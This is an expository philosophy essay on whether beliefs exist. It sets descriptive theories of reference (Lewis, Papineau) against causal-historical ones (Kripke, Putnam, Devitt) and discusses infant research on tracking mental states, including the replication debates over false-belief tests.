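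The first network spreads the information about all 16 sentences over the same connections, so each connection contributes to every answer and no unit or connection stores the sentence about dogs by itself. If Clouseau's memory were like this, his beliefs about the train and the hotel would not be separate items, so the first could not lead to the inference while the second did nothing. The second network has different connection strengths throughout, even though it gives the same answer about dogs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon could find no common feature, described in terms of units and connections, that makes both networks store "Dogs have fur".

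They conclude that if human memory works like these networks, it violates propositional modularity, and there are no beliefs. The networks are too small and simple to be evidence that human memory works this way, but they do show that a device can answer questions correctly without storing the information in separate pieces.

Andy Clark replied that beliefs could be causes even in such a system. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but she would have dialled whether or not she believed that cats have fur. On Clark's view, that difference is enough to make the belief about the crash a cause of the call, and nobody has to find a separate part of the network for each belief.

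Stich replies with the example of Clouseau. Suppose that only the belief about the train led to the inference, but that without it Clouseau would have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The belief about the train was still a cause of the inference. This is a good objection to Clark's test, but the same difficulty arises whenever there is a backup cause. If two people are about to throw stones at a window and only one does, that stone breaks the window, even if the other person would have broken it a moment later. The example therefore shows that Clark's test is too simple, but not that there could never be a fact about which belief in a network caused an inference.

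The step from propositional modularity to the existence of beliefs is weaker. Platitudes 7 and 8 in the table express two parts of propositional modularity, and together they are worth 5 of the 30 points. If only these two were false, the best candidate would still score 25 out of 30, or 83 percent, which fails the thick standard of 90 percent but easily passes the tolerant one. To reverse the tolerant verdict, these two platitudes would need to weigh at least as much as the other eight together. The weights are invented, but the example shows that the eliminativist would have to establish not only that common sense includes propositional modularity, but also that it matters more to what "belief" means than the platitudes about seeing, wanting and acting do.

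### Which assumptions define belief?

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit deny that it matters that much. In *In Defense of Folk Psychology* (1990), they argue that the platitudes that matter are modest claims about what beliefs and desires do, and that everyday behaviour already gives good reason to think them true. People respond to what is in front of them and act in ways that tend to get them what they want. Whatever inside them is responsible for this fills the roles of belief and desire. Neuroscientists can find out what it is, and may be surprised, but they are very unlikely to find that nothing fills those roles.

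This reply weakens the theory that defines "belief". As *How to Define Theoretical Terms* points out, a weaker theory is less likely to be true of nothing but more likely to be true of several things at once. When someone reaches for a cup, her visual system sets the width of her grip before her fingers arrive. The state that does this depends on what she sees, helps her get the cup she wants and can be accurate or inaccurate, so it comes close to fitting the first three platitudes. Few people would call it a belief. But if it fitted those platitudes as well as the state responsible for her opinion of the government does, "belief" would name neither state under Lewis's rule. Adding the fourth platitude, about inference, probably excludes the state that sets her grip. A defender of beliefs therefore needs a description with some content, and can't keep removing whatever science threatens.

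Papineau thinks there may be no fact about exactly which assumptions belong to the description. He sorts them into those that definitely help to define a term ("yes"), those that definitely do not ("no"), and those for which nothing settles the matter ("perhaps"). This imprecision is usually harmless. If only one thing fits the "yes" assumptions, and it also fits all the "perhaps" assumptions, the term refers to that thing whichever "perhaps" assumptions we include in the description.

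The same reasoning gives a more exact answer to the problem of the two sisters who disagree about anger. They refer to the same state if, for each sister, that state fits her most demanding description and no other state fits even her least demanding one.

The imprecision causes problems when a discovery shows that something fits the "yes" assumptions but not the "perhaps" ones. Papineau's example is belief. Suppose that only one kind of state fits the "yes" assumptions, but that it lacks the internal causal structure people expect beliefs to have, and that this expectation belongs to the "perhaps" group. Then "there are no beliefs" and "there are beliefs, but they are not built as people thought" are equally good descriptions. Papineau only supposes this, because he doubts that the connectionists are right about the brain. But if they are right, the meaning of "belief" does not settle whether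 the eliminativist or the defender of beliefs is correct.

Papineau finds the same pattern in the history of science. Physicists once thought that heat was a fluid, caloric, which flowed from hot bodies to cold ones, and that electricity was also a fluid. They were wrong about both in similar ways, yet people now say that electricity exists and caloric does not. He suspects that the explanation is partly social. Scientists keep a tradition's words when they want to present themselves as continuing it, and say that its objects never existed when they want to break with it. If he is right, a future generation could stop talking about beliefs even though another generation with the same findings would have described them as discoveries about beliefs.

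To find out which group an assumption belongs to, he suggests asking speakers what they would say if nothing fitted it. Some might answer that there would then be no beliefs, others that beliefs would lack the feature, and others that they did not know. Widespread uncertainty would be evidence that the assumption belongs to the "perhaps" group. This result seems likely for propositional modularity, since most people have never considered whether their memories are stored separately.

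On Papineau's view, the dispute is only partly about words. Anyone who finds "belief" too imprecise can replace it with a Ramsey sentence, which uses only terms we already understand: there is a kind of state that seeing typically causes, that guides action, and whose instances a person can lose one at a time. Whether that sentence is true depends on the brain. The only thing left to decide is whether to call a state a belief if it fits part of the sentence. Stich later went further and doubted that any theory of reference could settle whether beliefs exist.

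Eliminativists also have to say what they mean by "folk psychology" when they call it false. On what Stich and Ravenscroft call the external reading, it is the platitudes that people accept, or a tidy theory from which those platitudes follow. On the internal reading, it is whatever in people's heads enables them to explain and predict behaviour.

The internal reading could undermine the second premise of the eliminativist argument. People might predict one another by following rules that, like instructions for tying shoelaces, can work well or badly but are neither true nor false. Or they might rely on a connectionist network whose information has no single translation into sentences. In either case, folk psychology would make no claims that could be false. Eliminativists use connectionism to argue that memory is not what common sense takes it to be, but if connectionism also explains how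 people understand one another, there may be no internal theory for eliminativists to call false.

People may also predict what others will do by simulation. They imagine having the other person's beliefs and desires, work out what they themselves would then decide to do, and predict that the other person will do the same. Stich had earlier argued, with Shaun Nichols, that eliminativism would collapse if this were correct, because there would be no theory to be false. He and Ravenscroft withdraw that claim. People who simulate one another still accept platitudes about beliefs, and those platitudes could be false. If people do rely on simulation, eliminativists would only have to adopt the external reading.

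That reading suits Lewis's definition and guarantees that there is something that can be true or false. But Stich and Ravenscroft point out that several equally simple theories may organise the same platitudes differently, and that these theories' deeper concepts may be unfamiliar to people who accept the platitudes. Propositional modularity looks like part of such a theory. Hardly anyone would volunteer it, although most people find it natural to ask which belief led Clouseau to his conclusion. An eliminativist could use that reaction as evidence that ordinary people are committed to discrete beliefs. A defender could reply that people are committed only to some difference between the cases, which a network might provide in a way nobody has yet worked out.

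## The causal-historical view: a term names the state it was first attached to

On the causal-historical theory, a word keeps the referent that speakers first attached it to, however mistaken they are about it. If "belief" and "anger" work like this, a community could be wrong about nearly everything it says about these states and still be talking about them. On a descriptive theory, even a tolerant one, a large enough mistake would leave the words without referents.

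### When the best fit is the wrong man

The argument began with proper names. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1972) attacked the cluster theory, on which a name refers to whoever has most of the properties that a speaker ascribes to its bearer, though some properties may count for more than others. State K was scored on the ten platitudes about belief in the same way. Kripke objected that the person with the highest score may not be the person the name refers to.

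The only thing many people have heard about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that no consistent set of axioms is enough to prove every truth about whole numbers). Kripke asks us to suppose that a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Schmidt, not Gödel, would then fit the description "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". If that description determined whom the name "Gödel" refers to, people who say "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" would be saying something true about Schmidt. Kripke thinks they would plainly be saying something false about Gödel, though later surveys found that not everyone agrees.

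Kripke also gives a real example. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms for the natural numbers, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first. If so, these people are mistaken about Peano, yet the cluster theory implies that their belief is true, because on that theory they refer to Dedekind when they say "Peano".

In both cases the description fits somebody else. Eliminativists claim instead that the description of belief fits nothing, which is closer to Kripke's example of Jonah. Biblical scholars generally hold that Jonah was a real prophet, but that no fish swallowed him and he never went to preach in Nineveh. The description may fit nobody. The scholars conclude that the book is a legend about a real man, and someone who doubts common-sense psychology could likewise conclude that it is a legend about real states.

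A descriptive theorist might try a more careful description, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". Kripke replies that this is circular. People can attribute a proof to Gödel only if they can already refer to him, and if each of them means by "Gödel" only "the man the others attribute it to", none of them refers to anyone. "Anger is whatever state people around here call anger" is circular in the same way, so at least one person must be able to refer to the state by some other means.

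Kripke's examples are compatible with some description fitting the referent. Robert Nozick pointed out to him that any correct theory of reference would itself supply one, "whatever meets the theory's conditions". But speakers don't have this kind of description in mind when they use a name. For mental-state words, the issue is whether the folk theory in particular has to fit the referent.

### How a word gets its referent and keeps it

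Michael Devitt's *Reference* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the causal alternative to descriptive theories. Someone first names a thing, usually while perceiving it, as when parents name a baby. The parents' causal contact with the baby grounds the name in it, and they need no description that singles the baby out.

Kripke also allows that people can name something they have not perceived. His example is Neptune, which he supposes an astronomer named, before anyone had seen it, as the planet that was disturbing the orbits of other planets. The description fixes the reference of the name but does not become its meaning. Similarly, if someone introduces "metre" as the length of a certain stick, it is still true that the stick would have been longer than a metre if it had been hotter. The description may even be false, as when people picked out Phosphorus as the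 morning star, although it is a planet.

Most people who use a name have never met its bearer. Kripke describes someone who hears of Richard Feynman in the marketplace and knows only that he is a physicist. This person could hardly tell Feynman from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann, and has forgotten who mentioned him. He still refers to Feynman, because he got the name from someone who got it from someone else, in a chain that leads back to Feynman himself. Devitt calls this reference borrowing. He likes to say that descriptive theories put "far too large an epistemic burden" on speakers by requiring everybody to have an identifying description.

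A speaker borrows a name's reference only if she intends to use the name for the same individual as the person she heard it from. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he hasn't borrowed its reference, because he lacks this intention. Raatikainen explains in *Theories of Reference* that, on Devitt's account, the borrower needs the intention only when she picks up the name, and need not think about where she got it each time she uses it. A chain can also lead back to something the word no longer names. The name "Santa Claus" may come from a historical saint, but Kripke doubts that children who use it are referring to him. Kripke had no exact conditions to rule out such cases, and he claimed to offer only a better picture than the descriptive one.

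"Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland and now refers to an island, so a name's first use can't permanently settle its referent. Devitt explains such changes by arguing that people ground a name many times, since each use in the presence of its bearer links the two again. Once enough people had used "Madagascar" while looking at the island, the name referred to the island.

Repeated grounding matters even more for words about the mind, because nobody knows who first used a word for anger or in what situation. The theory doesn't require such a founding event. A father grounds the word again when he tells his screaming daughter that she is angry, and so does a woman who calls herself angry during a quarrel. The word's reference depends on which state was present in most of these episodes.

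### From samples to a kind

A baby's name refers to one baby, but "gold" refers to all gold, including gold that nobody has found. Speakers have encountered only a few samples, so something must determine what else the word applies to. Hilary Putnam proposed that the word applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples.

Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes has a long chemical formula, shortened to XYZ, instead of H2O. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the local English speakers call it "water". In 1750, no one on either planet could have told the liquids apart, and a typical speaker on each would have had exactly the same thoughts and described "water" in the same words. Yet Putnam holds that the Earth speaker was referring to H2O and the Twin Earth speaker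 to XYZ. An Earth speaker who came across a glass of XYZ would have mistakenly called it water.

On his account, someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" applies the word to anything that is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Scientists may take a long time to find out what makes two samples the same liquid. The speaker also assumes that the sample is normal. If the glass turns out to hold gin, she takes the definition back, so a few bad samples don't change what the word refers to.

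Twin Earth doesn't rule out every description. "The clear liquid in our lakes" describes H2O when an Earth speaker uses it and XYZ when his twin does, and Putnam himself says that "water" has a hidden reference to the stuff "around here". His example of gold is harder for a descriptive theory to handle. Suppose a piece of metal with a different structure from gold would have passed every test for gold that Archimedes knew. Putnam holds that Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold. If someone had shown him that it melted at a different temperature from the rest of his gold, he would have begun to doubt it himself, which suggests that he never used the word to mean "whatever passes my tests". A descriptive theorist can fairly reply that Archimedes' description included "has the same inner structure as the usual stuff", but that description includes so little that he could be wrong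 about almost everything else he believed about gold.

Even if the folk theory does not determine what a mental-state term refers to, it still has a use. Putnam calls the standard picture that speakers associate with a kind its stereotype. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes, which helps people learn the word and recognise tigers, even though some albino tigers have none. The platitudes about anger could play the same role. Someone who had never heard that insults make people angry would have trouble using the word "anger", but a person who is not bothered by insults could still get angry.

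Some stereotypes are too weak for a speaker to recognise the kind by them. Putnam says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his ideas of the two are identical. His words still refer to different trees, because other people in his community can tell them apart. He calls this the division of linguistic labour, and compares such words to a steamship, which takes many people to operate. A person who has never felt jealous can talk about jealousy in the same way. No community has experts who can test for belief as a jeweller tests for gold, but the 1750 example implies that a word can have a definite referent before such experts exist.

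### Naming a cause by its symptoms

Nobody can point to a belief the way they can point to a glass of water. Putnam had already suggested a way round this problem in "Brains and Behavior" (1963), an attack on behaviourism in which he compared "pain" to the name of a disease. Doctors named polio when they knew it only by its symptoms, but the name referred to whatever normally caused those symptoms. So after the virus was discovered, doctors could say that some patients with the typical symptoms had a different illness, and that many people with no symptoms had polio. Putnam argued that pain is likewise a cause of groans and winces, and can occur without them. He imagined "super-spartans", who have trained themselves never to show pain but feel it like anyone else.

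This shows how people could ground a word in a state they can't observe. They see its effects and name the cause. But any effect has many causes, so seeing the effects doesn't determine which cause the word names. Philosophers call this the qua problem.

"The cause of these symptoms" is itself a description, and Lewis also defined pain by its causes and effects. But Lewis requires the state to fit most of the platitudes, while on Putnam's comparison the state only has to be what caused the symptoms in the normal cases. Doctors could have been wrong about how polio spreads, whom it attacks and which part of the body it damages, and their beliefs would still have been about polio.

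Kripke argues that people first picked out light by the visual impressions it gives them, but that "light" does not mean "whatever gives people visual impressions". If everybody were blind, there would still be light. If sound waves gave some creature the same visual impressions that light gives us, those sound waves would not be light. Likewise, anger could exist where it never leads to shouting, and a different state that made people shout would not be anger. On this view "anger" works like a colour word and not like "wink", so even if the usual American causes and effects of anger were absent on Ifaluk, that would not show that the islanders have no anger.

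William Lycan extends this treatment to belief. In *Judgement and Justification* (1988), quoted in *Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009), he says he would give up "fairly large chunks" of the common-sense theory of belief and desire and decide that "we were just wrong about a lot of things", without inferring that we had stopped talking about belief. He rejects the eliminativists' premise about reference because he leans towards Putnam's theory and away from Lewis's.

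Unlike a descriptive theory, a causal-historical theory does not require state K to reach a minimum score to count as belief. If K was the state at work in people when they learned and used the word "belief", then K is belief, and it would still be belief if it had scored 4 points instead of 18.

Putnam discusses a similar disagreement about what we would say if we discovered that every cat there has ever been is a robot controlled remotely from Mars. Putnam thinks we would say that cats had turned out to be robots. Jerrold Katz thought it would be more accurate to say that there were no cats. Putnam's description seems more natural, and Lycan's view of belief has the same form.

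Unlike "cat", some words do not name the thing that speakers regularly apply them to. *Causal theories of reference* describes a devout man who worships Venus, the goddess of love. Each morning and evening he looks at the planet and says "There is Venus", and he never applies the name to anything else in the sky. If he learned that he had been looking at a lifeless planet, he would probably say that he had never seen Venus. A causal-historical theorist can answer that worshippers named the goddess first and later mistook the planet for her, so the man's sightings did not ground the name. That answer seems right, but it depends on the word's history, and no one has a comparable history for "belief".

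Mallon and colleagues say that Lycan, in reply to the eliminativists, concludes that beliefs do exist. The causal-historical theory removes an argument against beliefs, but it does not by itself show that there are any. For that, Lycan needs the further claim that people who used the word "belief" were in contact with some state of the right sort.

### Two villages and one state

Suppose that two villages, one in the hills and one on the coast, have had no contact. People in the hills have the word *kesh*. They say that *kesh* is a heat that collects in the liver, that only adults get it, and that only revenge will cool it. People on the coast have the word *oru*. They say that *oru* is a spirit that blows in from the sea, that it enters infants as readily as adults, and that it leaves anyone who sits still. The two theories contradict each other. Suppose also that both are mostly false.

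But the words came into use in similar scenes. In the hills, a man finds that his neighbour has moved a boundary stone. He goes red and raises his voice, and his aunt tells the children that he is *kesh*. On the coast, a woman finds that someone has cut her nets. She grips the rail of her boat and won't speak, and her father says that *oru* has got into her. Suppose one kind of psychological state, S, is present in both scenes and in nearly all the others in which the villagers teach and use these words.

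If each theory consists of ten equally important platitudes, S might fit three of those about *kesh* and two of those about *oru*. On a descriptive theory that requires more than half, neither word refers to anything, while on the causal-historical theory both refer to S. A trader from the coast might tell a hill farmer that the farmer's rage came in from the sea, and the farmer might answer that it came from his liver. The descriptive theory implies that each is talking about something that does not exist, whereas on the causal-historical theory they are disagreeing about the farmer's state and both are wrong.

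The trader and the farmer could not find this out by comparing definitions. Kripke discusses W. V. Quine's example of a mountain that people call Everest when they see it from one side and Gaurisanker when they see it from the other. (The geography is wrong, as Quine admitted.) They could not have learned from a dictionary that there was only one mountain. Similarly, whether *kesh* is *oru* depends on what goes on inside the villagers, which someone would have to investigate.

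Small changes to the example make the result less clear. If one coastal scene in fifty had involved fear instead of S, the villagers would have misapplied *oru* now and then. If half of the scenes had involved fear, there might be no fact about which of the two states the word names. The referent is also unclear if the hill people use *kesh* only of someone who really has suffered a wrong. Every episode of *kesh* is then an episode of both S and justified S, and the word could name either. The islanders of Ifaluk use *song* in much this way. So the causal-historical theory leaves open whether *song* and "anger" refer to the same state, even if the same state was present every time people used either word. But on this theory, we can't infer that two words have different referents just because people have different beliefs about what they name.

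### Pain, belief and how things feel

Kripke thought that "pain" differs from "heat" and "light" in an important way. Some philosophers held that pain is a physical state, by convention taken to be the stimulation of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre), just as heat is the motion of molecules. Kripke rejected the comparison. People identified heat by the sensation it causes, but heat could exist without anyone feeling it, and something else could cause the same sensation, so what heat was remained to be discovered.

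In the last of his lectures, he argues that there is no such room with pain. People pick out pain by how it feels, and the feeling is the pain itself, not an effect that pain happens to have. A state would be pain if and only if it felt like pain, whatever was happening in the nerves.

Kripke concluded that pain is probably not a brain state. Many philosophers disagree, but his claim about reference does not depend on that conclusion. If the claim is right, "pain" does not refer to whatever shares a hidden nature with familiar pains. People could be wrong about what causes pain, what relieves it and whether the gods send it as a punishment, but they could hardly be wrong that it exists. An eliminativist who wants to deny beliefs but not pain might welcome this. Lewis's definition ties the words "belief" and "pain" together, but if the feeling alone fixes what "pain" refers to, the word does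 not depend on the rest of the folk theory.

Putnam's comparison with disease leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose that one bodily state causes groaning and flinching in all the ordinary cases, but sometimes occurs without any feeling. If pain is like polio, the unfelt cases are pain without one of its symptoms, whereas on Kripke's view they are not pain. Ordinary speech doesn't help much in deciding between these views, because a footballer who discovers a broken toe after the match might say either that it didn't hurt until then or that he had been too busy to notice the pain.

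Belief is a clearer case. It has no characteristic feeling, as Needham argued, and people keep most of their beliefs while asleep. Someone can also be wrong about what she believes. She may sincerely say that a ladder is safe and then find that she won't climb it. Because she can seem to herself to believe something she doesn't, Kripke's point about pain doesn't extend to belief, which may have a nature that nobody yet knows. Anger falls between pain and belief. It usually has a feel, but a man can shout that he is not angry and be mistaken, and his friends may notice his anger before he does. The feeling probably helps people identify anger, as the sensation of warmth helps them identify heat, without being all there is to anger.

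### Kinds that have a job instead of an essence

All gold has atomic number 79, but beliefs may have nothing comparable in common, and Lycan himself doesn't think they share a physical make-up. In *On Removing Puzzles about Belief Ascription*, a critical discussion of Lycan's book, Devitt (1990) sets out the account of belief that he and Lycan share. On this account, a person who believes something has a sentence-like representation stored in her mind, and the way her mind stores it makes it a belief rather than a desire. Belief is then a functional kind, meaning that its members all do the same job. This creates a difficulty for Lycan, who borrowed his theory of reference from cases like gold. If belief is whatever does a certain job, it seems that people could name it only by describing that job, which would be a descriptive theory again.

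*Causal theories of reference* argues that nothing in Kripke's account restricts it to natural kinds. Somebody could have introduced "sofa" or "contract" by describing what such things are for, and later speakers could use the word without knowing that description. Putnam also applied his theory to artefacts. He thought that if all the things we call pencils were discovered to be living organisms, people could say that pencils had turned out to be organisms.

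Putnam also says that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important properties, and that importance depends on people's interests. Chemical structure is usually important, but someone who uses XYZ as water may call it water. Biologists can also differ over which properties are important. If an animal matched a dog in every gene and molecule but had an entirely separate evolutionary history, a molecular biologist would count it as a dog and an evolutionary biologist would not, as the same work notes. So if people who coin a mental-state word care most about what a state does, their word can refer to a functional kind.

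People referred to hearts long before they knew what hearts do. They attached the word to organs they had seen in slaughtered animals. Aristotle thought the heart was the seat of sensation, and physicians did not know that it pumps blood around the body in a circuit until William Harvey argued for this in 1628. Yet pumping blood is plausibly what makes something a heart, which is why a machine that pumps blood can be an artificial heart. Grounding can therefore reach a functional kind even when the people who name it are wrong about its function.

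What the word refers to also depends on what investigators find behind the samples. Putnam discusses several possibilities, which have different consequences for belief.

| What lies behind the samples | Putnam's example | What "belief" would refer to |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying nature | Water | States with that nature |
| Two underlying natures | Jade, which is either jadeite or nephrite | Two kinds of belief |
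| No shared nature, only similar symptoms | Some diseases | Whatever shows enough of the symptoms |

If Stich was right to suggest that speech and other behaviour draw on separate systems, belief could be like jade, with one kind guiding what people say and another what they do. On a descriptive theory, the same finding counts against there being any beliefs. The last row is even less favourable to the eliminativist. If people who answer questions, draw conclusions and act on them have nothing relevant in common internally, Putnam's rule implies that they still have beliefs, because superficial features then determine what the term refers to. But the platitudes describe those same features, so reference in this case depends on description.

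Description also plays a larger part in grounding "belief" than in grounding "heart". People can see a heart before they know what it does. They could pick out belief only through its effects, and these effects are a large part of its job. To name it, they had to be right that something in people takes in what they see and guides what they do. Devitt and Kim Sterelny concede in *Language and Reality* (1987) that even a person naming an animal needs a general category such as "animal", and that their theory must therefore be "descriptive-causal". Raatikainen considers this harmless, because a category as broad as "animal" could never determine a referent alone. "A state that takes in what people see and guides what they do" is much more specific. It amounts to the first two of the ten platitudes about belief, which are the kind of modest claim that Jackson and Pettit rely on. For belief, then,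 the causal-historical theory is close to a thin descriptive theory, although it still requires that the state was there when people used the word.

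## How children could latch on to states they cannot yet describe

If people can ground the word "anger" only by describing what anger does, the causal-historical theory depends on part of the folk theory that it was meant to do without. It can avoid this only if people have some other way of being in contact with a state they cannot see.

Michael and MacLeod (2013), in *Applying the Causal Theory of Reference to Intentional Concepts*, suggest that bodily responses put children in contact with mental states. Long before infants can describe these states, they copy other people's movements, catch their emotions and look where they look. Michael and MacLeod compare these responses to scientific instruments, which can keep a researcher in contact with something she does not yet understand. Thermometers, for example, responded to temperature even when the people reading them thought that heat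 was a fluid. A baby who cries when another baby cries may be in contact with distress in a similar way.

Their account of concepts aims to explain what a child's thoughts about anger refer to, whether or not she can say the word "anger". It would also help to explain how she learns the word, because when her father says that her brother is angry, she is already responding to the state he is naming.

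### Concepts without definitions

Other philosophers had already developed causal theories of concepts in general, and Michael and MacLeod draw on several without choosing between them. These theories do not require an initial act of naming, since concepts are not introduced that way.

Jerry Fodor held that a concept refers to the things that activate it in a lawlike way, so a person's concept of a dog refers to dogs because dogs reliably activate it. But wolves will activate it too if she can't tell them from dogs. Fodor replied that wolves would not activate the concept if dogs didn't, but dogs would still activate it if wolves didn't. Since the connection with wolves depends on the connection with dogs and not the other way round, the concept refers only to dogs.

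On Ruth Millikan's theory, a concept refers to whatever it has the biological function of tracking. People have a concept of tigers because it has enabled them to recognise tigers when they meet them again. She thought that children can keep track of a thing before they connect any particular properties with it. In an experiment by Xu and Carey, 10-month-olds showed renewed interest when one object turned into two, but not when a yellow duck turned into a white ball. They seemed to be following an object without paying attention to what kind it was.

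Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis asked how a learner could acquire the connection that Fodor described. They called whatever keeps a concept connected to its referent a sustaining mechanism. For the concept of a tiger, the mechanism might combine an ability to recognise a tiger's typical shape, size, markings and movements with a disposition to count something as a tiger only if it shares the essential property of typical tigers. Like Putnam's stereotypes, the typical look helps the child find tigers but doesn't define them.

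Mental states have no shape or markings. Michael and MacLeod therefore look for a sustaining mechanism in the child's bodily responses to other people.

### Copying, catching and following

They think that a response can connect a child's concept to a mental state if it meets three conditions:

1. It puts her in causal contact with the state early in the development of the concept.
2. It continues for long enough that she can build on this contact.
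3. She treats it as a source of information about the state, which means assuming that something unobserved lies behind the behaviour.

They test three kinds of response against these conditions.

| Response | Early contact | Continuity | Earliest sign that the child looks for a state behind the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | First year | Adults copy faces, postures and mannerisms | About 14 months |
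| Emotional contagion | Minutes after birth | Adults catch one another's emotions | About 6 months |
| Gaze following | By 6 months, possibly by 10 weeks | Continues throughout development | About 8 months |

The first two conditions are fairly easy to meet. Michael and MacLeod's argument relies on children mimicking others within the first year, which nobody disputes. It doesn't depend on imitation by newborns, which Meltzoff and Moore reported in 1977, Anisfeld questioned in 1991, and Michael and MacLeod call controversial.

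The third condition matters most, because a response could begin early and last for life without giving the child any information about minds. The evidence that mimicry meets this condition is that infants copy selectively. At about 14 months, they copy the parts of an action that matter to its goal and leave out the rest. At 18 months, after watching an adult try and fail to do something, they can do what the adult was trying to do instead of copying the failed movements.

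Emotional contagion begins as little more than contagious crying. By about six months, babies and their caregivers exchange different expressions of the same emotion. For example, a baby might answer a delighted voice with a delighted wriggle. The psychologist Daniel Stern argued that the baby is treating the sound and the movement as signs of one underlying feeling. This may read too much into the behavior, since the baby might only be matching the energy of the movement to the energy of the sound. The evidence is better at about nine months, when infants treat an object as dangerous or disgusting if a caregiver looks at it with fear or disgust. This shows that they are responding to what the emotion is about as well as to its expression.

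Michael and MacLeod concede that early gaze following may be a reflex. Newborns two to five days old look longer at a photograph of a face whose eyes are turned towards them, but this shows only that eyes attract them. By eight months, infants follow an adult's gaze selectively when her intention is unclear, for example when she is playing with an object and abruptly cups her hands over it. They seem to be using her gaze to work out what she is doing. By nine months, they hold objects up for another person and check whether that person is looking.

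This is a reasonable case for attention, intention and emotion, but none of the three responses is a response to belief, and the eliminativists' argument is mainly about belief. A person's gaze may reveal what she is looking at, but not that she thinks the shop closes at six. To extend the account to belief, Michael and MacLeod turn to experiments on whether infants understand that other people can be mistaken.

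### Do infants track false beliefs?

In the standard test, a child hears about someone who puts an object in one place and doesn't see it being moved to another. The experimenter asks where this person will look for it. Children usually fail until after the age of four.

*Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes a nonverbal version of the false-belief task for 15-month-olds, which Onishi and Baillargeon published in 2005. Infants watched an actor search for a toy that had moved while she was away. They looked longer when she searched where the toy was than when she searched where she had left it. If infants look longer at what surprises them, they expected her to act on her false belief. Michael and MacLeod cite similar results with infants as young as 11 months.

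Sceptics replied that the infants might know only a rule about behaviour, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. Two studies cited by Michael and MacLeod make this less likely. In one, an agent with her back turned operated an apparatus that moved a ball from one bucket to another. She never saw the ball move, but 15-month-olds did not expect her to be wrong about where it was. In the other, 18-month-olds changed their expectations if someone told the agent that the ball had moved, but not if the speaker said that she liked the ball.

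Michael and MacLeod say that early success followed by years of failure on the verbal test is "precisely what the causal theory" would predict, because infants track the belief before they have the concepts and language to make use of what they track. They overstate the support for their theory. It requires contact early in the development of the concept of belief, but it doesn't specify whether this happens at 11 months or at three years. If infants had failed these tests too, that would not have counted against the theory.

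The evidence has also weakened since they wrote. They rely on a 2007 experiment by Southgate and colleagues, in which two-year-olds looked to the place where an agent with a false belief was about to search. Zimmer (2025) recounts in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* that two laboratories later failed to replicate it with a large sample, although some of the original researchers took part. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four kinds of nonverbal test and did not replicate the earlier findings on anticipatory looking or spontaneous communication. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) did replicate a finding that two-year-olds are sensitive to whether someone is ignorant. But the looking times of their 18-month-olds suggested no clear expectation about what a person with a false belief would do.

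In 2018, Kulke and Rakoczy reviewed 65 published and unpublished studies and found more failed and partial replications than successful ones. The method may explain some of the failures. In several experiments, many participants did not look ahead to the agent's next move even when she had no false belief, so researchers could not tell from their looking what they thought she believed. *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, a reply to three defenders of the infant findings, concludes that it remains "very much an open question" whether infants have a rich understanding of other minds.

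The largest attempt to settle the matter comes from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment. Schuwerk, Kampis and many colleagues tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months in 37 laboratories and 703 adults in 34. They started with the difference between knowledge and ignorance, which most researchers think children grasp before false belief. Zimmer, one of the researchers, includes the manuscript in her dissertation.

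Participants watched a cartoon in which a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one of the two lower exits and hides in the box next to it. The bear follows. While the bear is out of sight in the tunnel, participants can look ahead to the exit where they expect it to appear. After four rounds, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. In one condition, the bear sees where the mouse goes. In the other, the bear leaves after the mouse enters the tunnel and comes back only when the mouse is in the second box. The bear then enters the tunnel and the picture freezes for four seconds.

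The researchers measured how much of the time that participants spent looking at either exit went to the one beside the mouse. These are the approximate shares implied by their statistical model:

| | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults behaved as the researchers had predicted, and even seemed to expect an ignorant bear to go the wrong way. Toddlers showed the opposite difference, looking more at the mouse's exit when the bear did not know where the mouse was than when it did. The data were about 21 times more probable under a model that included this difference than under one that left it out. The toddlers' first looks provided only weak evidence of any difference.

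The toddlers had looked ahead correctly in the four practice rounds, so they understood what the bear wanted. While the mouse was changing boxes, adults looked back and forth between the two animals more often than toddlers did, so the toddlers may not have been watching the bear when it mattered. But that would explain no difference better than a reversed one. The researchers leave open whether toddlers lack the ability or the task failed to bring it out. More participants may not help. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a decade of ManyBabies projects that the methods have limitations that larger samples cannot fix.

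Some studies have still found what Michael and MacLeod would hope for. *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports three experiments with 118 toddlers aged 15 months. The toddlers watched one agent open the box that held the toy a third character wanted, while another agent opened the box where that toy used to be. If the agents had seen the toys change places, toddlers preferred the one who opened the right box. If the agents had not seen the change, toddlers preferred the one who opened the wrong box, as though they gave her credit for trying to help. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* reports the same pattern in an online experiment featuring rabbits, with 24 infants in each condition. The preferences were modest, at 58 and 57 percent of looking time, but the difference between the conditions was large by the usual statistical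 standards.

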